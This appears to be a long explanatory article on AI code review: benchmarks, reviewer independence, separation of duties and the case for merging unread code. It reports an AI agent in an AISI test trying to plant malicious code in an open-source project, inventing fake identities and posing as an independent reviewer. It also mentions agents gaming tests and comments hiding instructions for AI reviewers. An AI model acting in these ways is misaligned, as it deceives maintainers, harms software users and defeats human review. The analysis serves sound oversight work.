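The company was also unusually easy to speed up. Much of its code was in newer repositories, where adopting AI raised developers' output by 44%. In repositories created before 2022, the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant. The company's target rewarded merging, which may have made colleagues more willing to approve each other's work. Its reviews were also quick to begin with. Even at the worst point, 90% of its merged pull requests were finished within 66 hours, whereas the average across the firms Chen and Stratton studied was seven days before agents arrived. A few abandoned pull requests can raise an average substantially, so the typical pull request at those firms probably took much less than seven days.

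Timing also explains some of the contrast. The company's delays grew through 2025, as they did elsewhere. Chen and Stratton's estimates average over the months after each firm adopted agents, so they would include a similar period of growing delays and could hide a later recovery at some firms.

The studies also measured delay differently. Within the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. This figure is much lower than 56%, but it excludes any delay that affects all pull requests. If a long queue doubled the wait for every pull request, this comparison would show no difference, while a comparison between firms would show the doubling.

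The company is known to have kept pace only in merged pull requests. The firms Chen and Stratton studied also merged more code, but they look less successful because the researchers could count completed tasks, which rose little. Nobody has counted completed tasks at the company, so its finished work may have doubled, or it may have risen as little as at the other firms.

Chen and Stratton's model predicts that output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries about what managers will do with figures like these. Five-year forecasts from a model fitted to a period of rapid change deserve little trust, but the gap between the two forecasts gives firms a reason to push for faster approvals. They could get them by giving reviewers better tools or by letting reviewers read less.

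## AI reviewers: how they work and what they catch

An AI reviewer is an AI system that reads a pull request and comments on it. Some teams also let it approve changes. It saves people time only if it finds real faults and checking its false alarms takes less time than reading the code would have.

### From diff to comment

To review the pull request that corrects the web shop's page count, an AI reviewer starts with the diff, the title and the description. It then gathers related code, since the diff doesn't show which other parts of the shop use the same calculation. One or more models propose possible problems, for example that a search with no results now leads to a "page 0". A further step tries to remove the wrong ones. The system ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

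Two current systems carry out these steps differently, according to their makers. Anthropic's documentation for Code Review describes several agents that read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each proposed problem against the code's actual behavior. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems and posts them with a summary. A review can start when somebody opens a pull request, after every push, or on request.

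*OpenCodeReview* (2026), a paper by the makers of the system of that name, describes a design that gives the agents less freedom. Fixed rules decide which files to review and what to look for, so the choice doesn't vary between runs. Agents review the files in parallel, with a limited set of tools for looking up code elsewhere. Another model then tries to disprove each comment using only the diff. It doesn't see what the first agent found, so that it won't just accept the same reasoning. The model could reject a correct comment about another file because the diff may not contain the evidence, although the makers say the filter doesn't discard real problems.

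CodeRabbit, which had more than 200,000 installations by March 2026, draws on more sources. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool maps the dependencies between parts of the codebase, runs more than 25 conventional code checkers and reads previous bug reports. It also stores developers' feedback on earlier comments.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recorded how ten models reviewed pull requests that each contained a bug. The models spent 75% of their steps reading and searching code, and only 8% running it. The six most advanced models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They usually looked in the right file but often misjudged the code in it. In one case, every model accepted a condition that did not do what was described in both the pull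 request description and a code comment.

### Precision, recall and the time to check comments

Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of its comments that point to a real defect.

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 30 real defects. An AI reviewer with a recall of 60% finds 18 of them and misses 12. If its precision is 30%, it makes 60 comments in total (18 ÷ 0.3), and people have to dismiss the 42 that are wrong. At three minutes a comment, checking all 60 takes three hours.

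That is ten minutes for each defect found, which most teams would gladly spend. The total is also small compared with the 65 hours that 100 reviews would take at 39 minutes each, the slow estimate from Google's figures. Reviewers would save time overall if the AI shortened each of their own reviews by two minutes.

However, the time spent per defect found is the time to check one comment divided by the precision, whatever the recall. At a precision of 8%, the same 18 defects would come with 225 comments, which would take more than 11 hours to check. Wrong comments may also take longer than three minutes each, because somebody has to confirm that the code is correct.

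A system that reports every possible problem will have high recall and low precision, and a cautious one will have the reverse. *OpenCodeReview* compares several systems on AACR-Bench, a set of 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
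| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Codex | 28% | 5% |

OpenCodeReview's makers produced these figures, so its good results need independent confirmation. The precision figures are probably too low for every system, because a correct comment counts as wrong if it isn't among the 1,505.

### Why changes don't measure correctness

A third common measure is the share of comments that lead to a change in the code. Researchers can calculate it without knowing which comments are right, so it doesn't measure correctness. A developer in a hurry may ignore a correct warning, or make a pointless edit to satisfy a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing.

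Coding agents seem prone to making pointless edits. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot reviewed pull requests, and agents running on Claude Haiku or Claude Sonnet responded to the reviews. On five pull requests without defects, agents running on each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. On 24 defective pull requests, Copilot's review made no significant difference to how often the agents repaired the defects. Counting only the edits would have made the reviews look useful, though five clean pull requests is a small sample.

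Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which pull request authors addressed 60% of comments from human reviewers but only between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. Human reviewers' comments are probably better on average, but authors also have more reason to respond to a colleague, who can withhold approval until they do and may be offended if ignored.

Martian's Code Review Bench rates AI reviewers by how developers behaved. CodeRabbit ranked first, with a combined score for precision and recall (F1) of 51.2%, according to *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* (Nakatsugawa, 2026). The benchmark is independent, but this account of it appears on CodeRabbit's own website.

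### How many known bugs they find

Two recent benchmarks instead start from bugs that people have confirmed and fixed. The newer one, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues at the software company Nutanix, 2026), traced 174 bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had nine AI systems review those pull requests. The two best systems, GPT-5-mini (33.7%) and GPT-5.2 (33.0%), each found about a third of the bugs. Both were set up to criticise and revise their own reviews.

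Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. When Pereira and colleagues compared one of the judges with three experienced developers on 60 comments, it agreed with the majority of the developers 71.7% of the time. Even if the 78.0% is somewhat too high, a team that evaluated the tool by how useful its comments were would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

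AI reviewers score much higher on the other benchmark, CRBugBench. It appears in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* and has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge, and in the rest, people discovered it afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, taking about ten minutes and costing about $3 per pull request. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells its own AI reviewer through GitHub.

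A third and 72% look hard to reconcile, but one model took part in both benchmarks.

| | CR-Bench-v2 | CRBugBench, bugs found after the merge | CRBugBench, bugs found before the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33.7% | 33.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 64.2% | 79.6% |

The bugs in CR-Bench-v2, like some of those in CRBugBench, were found after the merge. GPT-5-mini scored almost the same on these bugs in both benchmarks, though the close match is partly luck because the set-ups differed. Still, CRBugBench's higher scores seem to come mainly from newer models and from bugs that a human reviewer had already caught.

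Some of the progress between models also comes from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 wrote about 2.3 comments per pull request, and Opus 5 wrote about 6.3. The share of bugs found rose by 24 percentage points if the first five comments in each review count, but only from 36% to 42% if just the first one does. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it can't show how many of the extra comments were false alarms. At three minutes each, 6.3 comments take 19 minutes to check, about half of Google's 39 minutes for a whole review.

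The models found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. They did much better when the bug was visible in the diff. The researchers also built 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large firm. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on these tasks, and only 23% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks.

Neither benchmark includes bugs that nobody has found, so recall on known bugs may be a poor guide to recall on all bugs, especially subtle ones.

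### What developers tell CodeRabbit

Lin and colleagues studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They sorted 297 comments by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest. The shares below come from the paper's counts.

| Developer's response | Share of 31,073 comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Asked another person about it | 7.3% |
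| Rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the design was intentional | 13.3% |
| Rejected it as a matter of preference | 10.3% |
| Rejected it as outside the scope of the pull request | 5.7% |
| Rejected it as redundant | 2.6% |

Developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's comments, but this isn't its error rate. They called fewer than half of the rejected comments false alarms. In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned that an app would keep loading pages forever, and the developer replied that the server decides whether there is a next page. Many other rejected comments were reasonable but unwanted, such as a suggestion to handle errors in a prototype. Developers may also have been wrong to reject some comments.

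Lin and colleagues included only the 31,073 comments that had replies, 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit left in these projects. Developers may fix the code without replying when they agree with a comment, or stop reading the comments if they find them useless, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be much higher or lower than 36.4%. Among comments with replies, the accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month, which is encouraging, though the latest data are more than a year old.

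About 76% of CodeRabbit's comments concerned what the code does, and 24% how easy it is to understand and maintain. Beller and colleagues found almost the opposite when people reviewed one another's code, with 75% of the edits during review concerning maintenance. The two studies counted different things, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that CodeRabbit mostly gives feedback that human reviewers seldom gave. But developers rejected 36% of its comments about function as invalid, compared with 25% of those about maintenance.

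### Noise and abandoned pull requests

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to know whether poor comments from AI reviewers lead people to abandon pull requests. They compared 281 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset that only AI reviewers had commented on with 1,176 that only people had commented on. The AI-only group had a lower merge rate, and a larger share of its pull requests were closed without a merge (34.9% against 21.6%).

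Chowdhury and colleagues then examined the comments on the 98 closed pull requests in the AI-only group. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained keywords related to problems such as crashes, security holes or poor performance, and checked these matches by hand. On 60% of the pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal. They conclude that noise "substantially contributes" to abandonment.

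This doesn't follow, because they didn't examine the 127 merged pull requests in the same group, where the comments may have been just as noisy. A correct comment without a keyword also counted as noise. When both people and AI reviewers commented but people outnumbered the AI, projects merged 68.0% of the pull requests, almost the same as with people alone (68.4%). The AI's comments don't seem to do much harm when people are paying attention.

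### Faster decisions, but not clearly better ones

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI review, covering 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods, the first before AI review, the second with simpler AI reviewers that comment on the diff, and the third with agents that can look up other code and run tools. It measures speed as days from opening to decision per thousand changed lines.

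| How projects adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days per thousand lines before AI | Change by the agent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Heavy early use of simpler AI reviewers | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Little use until agents, then rapid adoption | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Dividing review time by the number of lines can make reviews seem faster than they are, because a pull request that still takes two days but has twice as many lines will seem twice as fast. But the share of reviews that took more than two days also fell, so at least part of the improvement looks real. There was no comparison group of projects without AI reviewers, so the projects might have become faster anyway.

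Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality, which they measured by "review smells", or signs that a review may have gone badly. These include a missing description, more than 500 changed lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. In the two later periods, 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one smell. The share was generally higher when AI reviewers were involved, at up to 94%.

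Most of this difference comes from the rule about relying on one reviewer. A project that sends every pull request to the same AI reviewer breaks that rule, however good the reviews are. The other smells didn't show the same increase. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made reviews worse. It also can't show whether reviews improved, because it didn't count defects.

Other evidence on speed is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study by Cihan and colleagues of 4,335 pull requests. In that study, developers acted on many of an AI reviewer's comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

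### Does AI review bring in more work?

An AI reviewer might save time on each pull request but still leave maintainers busier if fast feedback encourages people to submit more. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, tested this with GitHub's Copilot reviewer, released as a preview in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers of Python projects who started using it with 1,902 who didn't, using a staggered difference-in-differences design.

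After adopting Copilot as a reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more review comments on each. If that count includes Copilot's own comments, people may not have written more. When Copilot reviewed them, pull requests from people merged slightly faster, while those from bots merged more slowly.

Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level, so the extra work didn't come from a lasting rise in human contributions. Pull requests from bots kept increasing. Most of these bots are simpler programs than coding agents and follow fixed rules, for example to update software packages. Agents' accounts opened only 1.7% of all the pull requests.

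Xu and colleagues argue that quick, predictable feedback invites contributions, and that people then hand more of the work to bots. Quicker feedback could explain the early jump, but a bot that opens a pull request for every new package version will do so no matter who reviews it. Maintainers who turn on an AI reviewer may well be automating other things at the same time, or may turn it on because their project is growing. The study can't separate the reviewer's effect from the effects of other changes that happen at the same time.

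Even if Copilot caused the whole increase, the effect would be modest. A maintainer with 10% more pull requests spends no more time overall if each one takes about 9% less time. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the time people spent, so they can't tell whether each one took less. AI review may not relieve people either, since its use at Microsoft was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

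### Helping a reviewer and replacing one

An AI reviewer helps a human reviewer who still examines the change by pointing out a fault she would have missed or saving her a search. If she stops examining the change, the AI reviewer replaces her. Decisions can be faster in either case, and the record on GitHub may look the same.

In most of the projects in Zhong and colleagues' data, reviews were faster than those by people alone when an agent commented first or when several agents took part. In 75% to 95% of these faster reviews, the agents summarised the change and a person replied with a single short comment. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. He had evidently tried to reproduce the bug, but others who reply this briefly may have read only the summary.

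Some evidence suggests that AI can help. Zhong and colleagues cite a study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues in which AI assistance reduced reviewers' mental effort and improved their understanding. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer, which can't approve changes. The rise doesn't show that people examined more changes. In the earlier experiment with 29 professional developers, an automated review didn't help them find more serious faults or finish sooner.

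CRBugBench gives a rough idea of how many more bugs a team would miss if it dropped its human reviewers. For every 100 known bugs, people had caught 50 before the merge, the best AI reviewer found 72, and the two together would have found 82. Adding the AI to human review would therefore catch 32 more bugs, and then dropping the human reviewers would miss 10 of the 82. The 50 depends on how the researchers chose the bugs, so the comparison doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The 82 assumes that people would review just as carefully when they can see the AI's comments.

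Without human review, a team would lose more than help finding bugs. People were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintenance problems, and a change that no person reads doesn't spread knowledge of the code. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the change. Pereira and colleagues advise teams not to let AI reviewers decide what gets merged. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* would allow this only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

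## Independence: whether one AI can check another

Two checks are independent if the second is no more or less likely to miss a defect when the first has missed it. The benefit of adding an AI reviewer therefore depends on which defects it finds as well as how many.

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects, and two reviewers working alone each miss 30. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 defects the first missed, and 9 get past both. If the second instead misses 80% of what the first missed, it catches only 6 of them, and 24 get past both. Separate tests would rate the two reviewers as equally good in both cases, because each still misses 30 defects. A weaker second reviewer that missed half of all defects, but independently of the first, would be more useful than the one in the second case, because only 15 defects would get past both.

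The same reasoning applies when an AI reviewer checks an agent's change, because the agent has already missed whatever is wrong with it.

Even unrelated reviewers rarely miss defects independently, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. If their misses were fully independent, both would miss 9% of all defects. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% of all defects. Some overlap in what two reviewers miss is therefore normal and doesn't show that they think alike.

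### The same model

Review is least independent when an agent checks its own work in the conversation where it wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. Tests established which fixes worked. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working fix above a failing one.

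This probability was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so later in the conversation where it had written the fix, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of fixes that didn't work. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor having it reason more made much difference.

Starting a new conversation for the review takes little effort and is evidently worth doing. But the benefit may be smaller for subtle bugs. A score of 0.99 is far higher than AI reviewers get on real pull requests, so many of the failing fixes were probably easy to spot.

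Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that higher marks alone don't prove it, because the judge's own answers may really be better. The marks have to be compared with an outside standard, which for code can be a set of tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives each program 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if not, subtracts 1 if the program passes its tests, and averages the results. A judge that approves 8 programs out of 10 when only 5 pass scores 0.3. This measures leniency but not accuracy, since a judge that approved the 5 bad programs and rejected the 5 good ones would score a perfect 0.

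A new conversation also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. They then simulated a majority vote, in which three or five programs run on the same input and the most common result wins. Voting corrects far fewer errors when the programs fail together than when they fail independently.

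When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved only 27% of the improvement that would have been possible with three programs if their failures had been independent, and 24% with five. The model wrote each program in response to a separate request, so starting a new conversation does not remove these shared failures. Changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

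These results concern writing code, so they are only indirect evidence about review. A model might notice a mistake when reading code even if it would have made the same mistake when writing the code itself.

### Similar training data

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code. When Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from at least two models, voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would give, which was clearly better than using one model. Of all pairs of programs, 66% failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. Some of this overlap will be due to difficulty alone.

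In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested checking directly, using 37 models and nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured a checker's gain as the percentage of accepted answers that were right minus the percentage of all answers that were right. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

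The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked a model from the same family, and largest across families. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones. None of the problems involved code, but this is good evidence that a second model should come from a different family. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also supports this. On all seven of its benchmarks, none of which involved code, choosing answers by agreement among models from several families worked better than having a single model judge its own candidates. A panel also combines several opinions, so the difference between families may explain only part of the improvement.

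It is less clear whether independence will improve as models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Some agreement above a third is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. An AI judge that would make the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

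Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. One possible explanation is that some of the questions strong models still get wrong have a mistaken answer key, so every good model would appear to make the same error on them.

### The same task description

Two reviewers who start from the same document can share its faults. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 student programmers at two universities work separately from one specification, each writing a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

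In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated this with 69 combinations of agent product, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the failures came from the step that decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different agent product helped little. Among pairs of programs that each failed on at least one input, 55% of those from different products failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same product.

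A majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million, which the paper presents as strong evidence for the method. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program, and less from correcting mistakes that several programs shared.

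Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The circle mistake looks more like ordinary bad geometry, but they also found that the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. It allowed two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results under the program's rule for comparing nearly equal numbers. A reviewer working from the same specification can't tell which method its writer intended. Extra AI reviewers also won't help if the web shop's bug report misdescribes the customers' complaint, because someone has to go back to the customers to find the mistake.

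### Tests written by the author

A reviewer who relies on an agent's own tests inherits any misunderstanding built into them. Running the code is still useful because the result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the code. A test's independence depends on who decided what the correct result should be.

Nogueira and colleagues used a model outside the comparison to write the test inputs and took the expected results from human-written solutions. A team rarely has a finished solution to compare against, but a developer can write down a few expected results before seeing the agent's code, for example that forty search results should fill two pages.

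Independent tests still catch only the faults they trigger. Ron and colleagues took the expected results for their 200 acceptance tests from a separate reference program, yet 21 of the 48 programs that passed later failed on some of the million inputs. Excluding the worst program, the other 20 failed on an average of about 400 inputs in a million. A program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

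### A persuasive explanation

An agent's pull request usually arrives with an explanation of why the change is right, and an AI reviewer may judge the explanation as much as the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, and changed only the surrounding text. Some versions attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others changed the wording of the task or included an earlier verdict on the code.

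All eight models were swayed by reassuring or alarming text. The researchers' measure of the shift between the two averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Alarming text made models flag more of both the vulnerable and the safe code, by nearly the same amount, so they were no better at finding faults. Some changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual vulnerability.

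A second AI reviewer that reads the first one's conclusions is less independent than one that doesn't. OpenCodeReview hides the first agent's findings from the model that checks them, which seems sensible. Hiding the whole pull request description would go too far, since reviewers need to know what a change is for. A team could instead show the reviewer the original request and withhold the author's argument that the solution works. It could also test its AI reviewer with a method from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which adds a long self-justifying note to one of two answers without changing the code.

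### Human reviewers depend on the author too

People are open to the same influences. In a classic experiment that Shahriar and colleagues describe, participants saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 estimated 45%, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%. An author's description can influence code reviewers in a similar way when they read it before the code, as reviewers in a study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues usually did.

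People's errors seem to be less correlated with one another than AI models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, so the gap on the same questions could be smaller, and forecasting is very different from code review.

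CRBugBench, the benchmark of known bugs, allows a rough check of how independent human and AI code reviewers are. Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, 36% of those that people found only afterwards, and 28% overall. A person and this AI reviewer therefore tend to miss the same bugs, but the overlap is much weaker than in the example where the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed. The comparison may overstate their independence, because some of the bugs found later could have been easy ones in code that nobody had read carefully.

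This supports keeping a person in the process even when an AI reviewer finds more bugs, provided she reads more than the AI's summary.

### Authors whose aims conflict with the reviewer's

All of these figures concern accidental mistakes. An author who wants to get a harmful change accepted can choose a fault the reviewer is likely to miss and an explanation the reviewer is likely to believe. A reviewer who catches 70% of accidental defects may catch far fewer deliberate ones, and tests with accidental defects can't show how many.

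In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off some safeguards. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

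A student had warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued with him from one account, then used a second to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the change and supported it. The student didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

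## Approval: who may authorise a merge and who answers for it

The agent in the AI Security Institute's test could argue with the maintainer and invent a second reviewer, but it still needed the maintainer to accept its change. A team that lets AI approve changes gives up that safeguard for some of its code and has to decide who answers for the result.

### Three things in one click

When a colleague approves the web shop's page-count fix, he judges that the change is sound, gives permission to merge it, and accepts some responsibility for what happens next.

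Judging a change, authorising its merge and handling any failure can fall to different people. A security specialist on another team might judge a change without having the power to merge it, and a manager might authorise an urgent fix without reading it. The engineer on call that night has to deal with any failure, even if she had no say in the decision.

Permission, judgement and responsibility are separated more often when agents are involved. When an agent approved changes through Manji's account at Bashi AI, it always used his permission but sometimes made the judgement itself. Pull request authors may also want permission without judgement. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Author and reviewer can also both avoid responsibility. Another reviewer pointed out that a reviewer can blame the AI for a critical comment,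 and the author can reply that he doesn't know why the AI wrote the code that way.

The person who answers for a change may have to explain it, repair it and bear the consequences if it does harm, such as losing colleagues' trust or a job. An agent can often explain and repair a change, but it has no job to lose, so nobody bears the consequences unless a person answers for the change.

### Separation of duties

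Separation of duties is the rule that nobody authorises their own work. A company that follows it won't let the clerk who enters an invoice also approve the payment. Whoever approves the payment may notice an honest mistake, and a dishonest clerk can't get a false invoice paid alone.

A repository can try to enforce the rule by requiring an approval from an account other than the author's, as Bashi AI did. A different account usually meant a different person when people wrote all the code, but it may not with agents.

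| How the change comes about | Approval from a different account? | People who had to agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes it and a colleague approves it | Yes | 2 |
| A developer submits an agent's work under her own name and a colleague approves it | Yes | 2 |
| A developer directs an agent that has its own account, then approves the result | Yes | 1 |
| A developer directs an agent and an AI reviewer approves the result | Yes | 1 |
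| An agent acts on a standing instruction and an AI reviewer approves the result | Yes | 0 |

Standing instructions are already in use. In an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, a member of Anthropic's staff described Claude Tag, an agent that works in chat channels. A team can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request for each, and tag the engineer who last worked on that code. She said it lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. The tagged engineer may be the first person to think about a particular change. If they approve it, they are the only person involved, even though they aren't approving their own request.

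A developer who directs an agent and then approves its work may well catch the agent's mistakes, but nothing stops her from approving malicious changes she requested herself, such as a backdoor into the shop's payment system.

Whether an AI reviewer restores the separation depends on who controls it. It can catch some honest mistakes, although it may share the author's blind spots. It does little to stop a dishonest developer who can edit its instructions or keep resubmitting a change until it approves. If it wrongly approves a harmful change 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the developer has a 67% chance of getting approval within five attempts. A human reviewer would probably become suspicious after refusing the change four times.

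An author can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the code, such as a comment telling it to overlook a flaw. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and that it doesn't affect human reviewers.

### The case for merging code that nobody has read

The most extreme rule comes from StrongDM, a security software company whose AI team began in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by the company's chief technology officer (McCarthy, 2026), includes "Code must not be reviewed by humans" among the team's rules. People specify what the software should do and correct the system that builds it, and agents do the rest. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, describes this as a level of AI adoption at which nobody even looks at the code.

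Other supporters go less far. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Team members may review pull requests but don't have to. *The End of Code Review* proposes letting agents approve most changes, but keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

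Anthropic's engineering post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* describes how the company replaced Git with its own system, Scion. According to Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026), the team still reviews Claude's changes but spends more of its review time on the purpose of each change and less on reading the code.

Together, these texts suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Tests can show whether software behaves as it should.
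2. After tests and AI review, a person who reads the code adds little.
3. Teams can undo the remaining faults quickly and cheaply.

If all three hold, making a change wait for a human reader costs more than it saves.

The volume of code makes the argument attractive. OpenAI's team merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and its codebase grew by nearly 700 lines per pull request. At 185 lines an hour, the faster of the two review rates estimated earlier from Google's figures, an engineer would need almost 13 hours a day to review her own output.

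Anthropic's merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 merges at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours a day. Anthropic says source control became its biggest development bottleneck as merges grew. If every change had still needed a careful human reader, review would presumably have been a bigger bottleneck.

### Testing behaviour

McCarthy's team began with tests that its agents could pass without writing correct code. The agents took shortcuts, such as making a function always return "true" to pass a narrow test, and could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore switched to "scenarios", which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish and are often stored outside the codebase. For the web shop, a scenario might be a customer who gets forty results, clicks through to the last page and expects to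 find products there.

The team runs the software through these scenarios many times and estimates the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. It has also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

OpenAI's agents can start a separate copy of the product for each change and operate it through a browser. Given a bug report, an agent can record a video of the failure, fix the bug, and record another video of the product working. Automatic rules also check how the parts of the program depend on one another.

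This is much stronger evidence than a set of tests the agent can edit. But a high satisfaction score can hide a rare and serious fault. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs go well, the score is 99.9%, even if customers see each other's addresses in the other ten. An imitation of Slack also reproduces only the behaviour its makers knew about. If the imitation and the product share a mistaken assumption, every scenario will pass.

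Testing is weakest against deliberate faults. Test scenarios won't reveal a hidden login unless they use its secret password, though someone who read the code might notice it. This matters more for a company that sells security software than for most. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security problems, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable or secure the software is.

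### What reading adds

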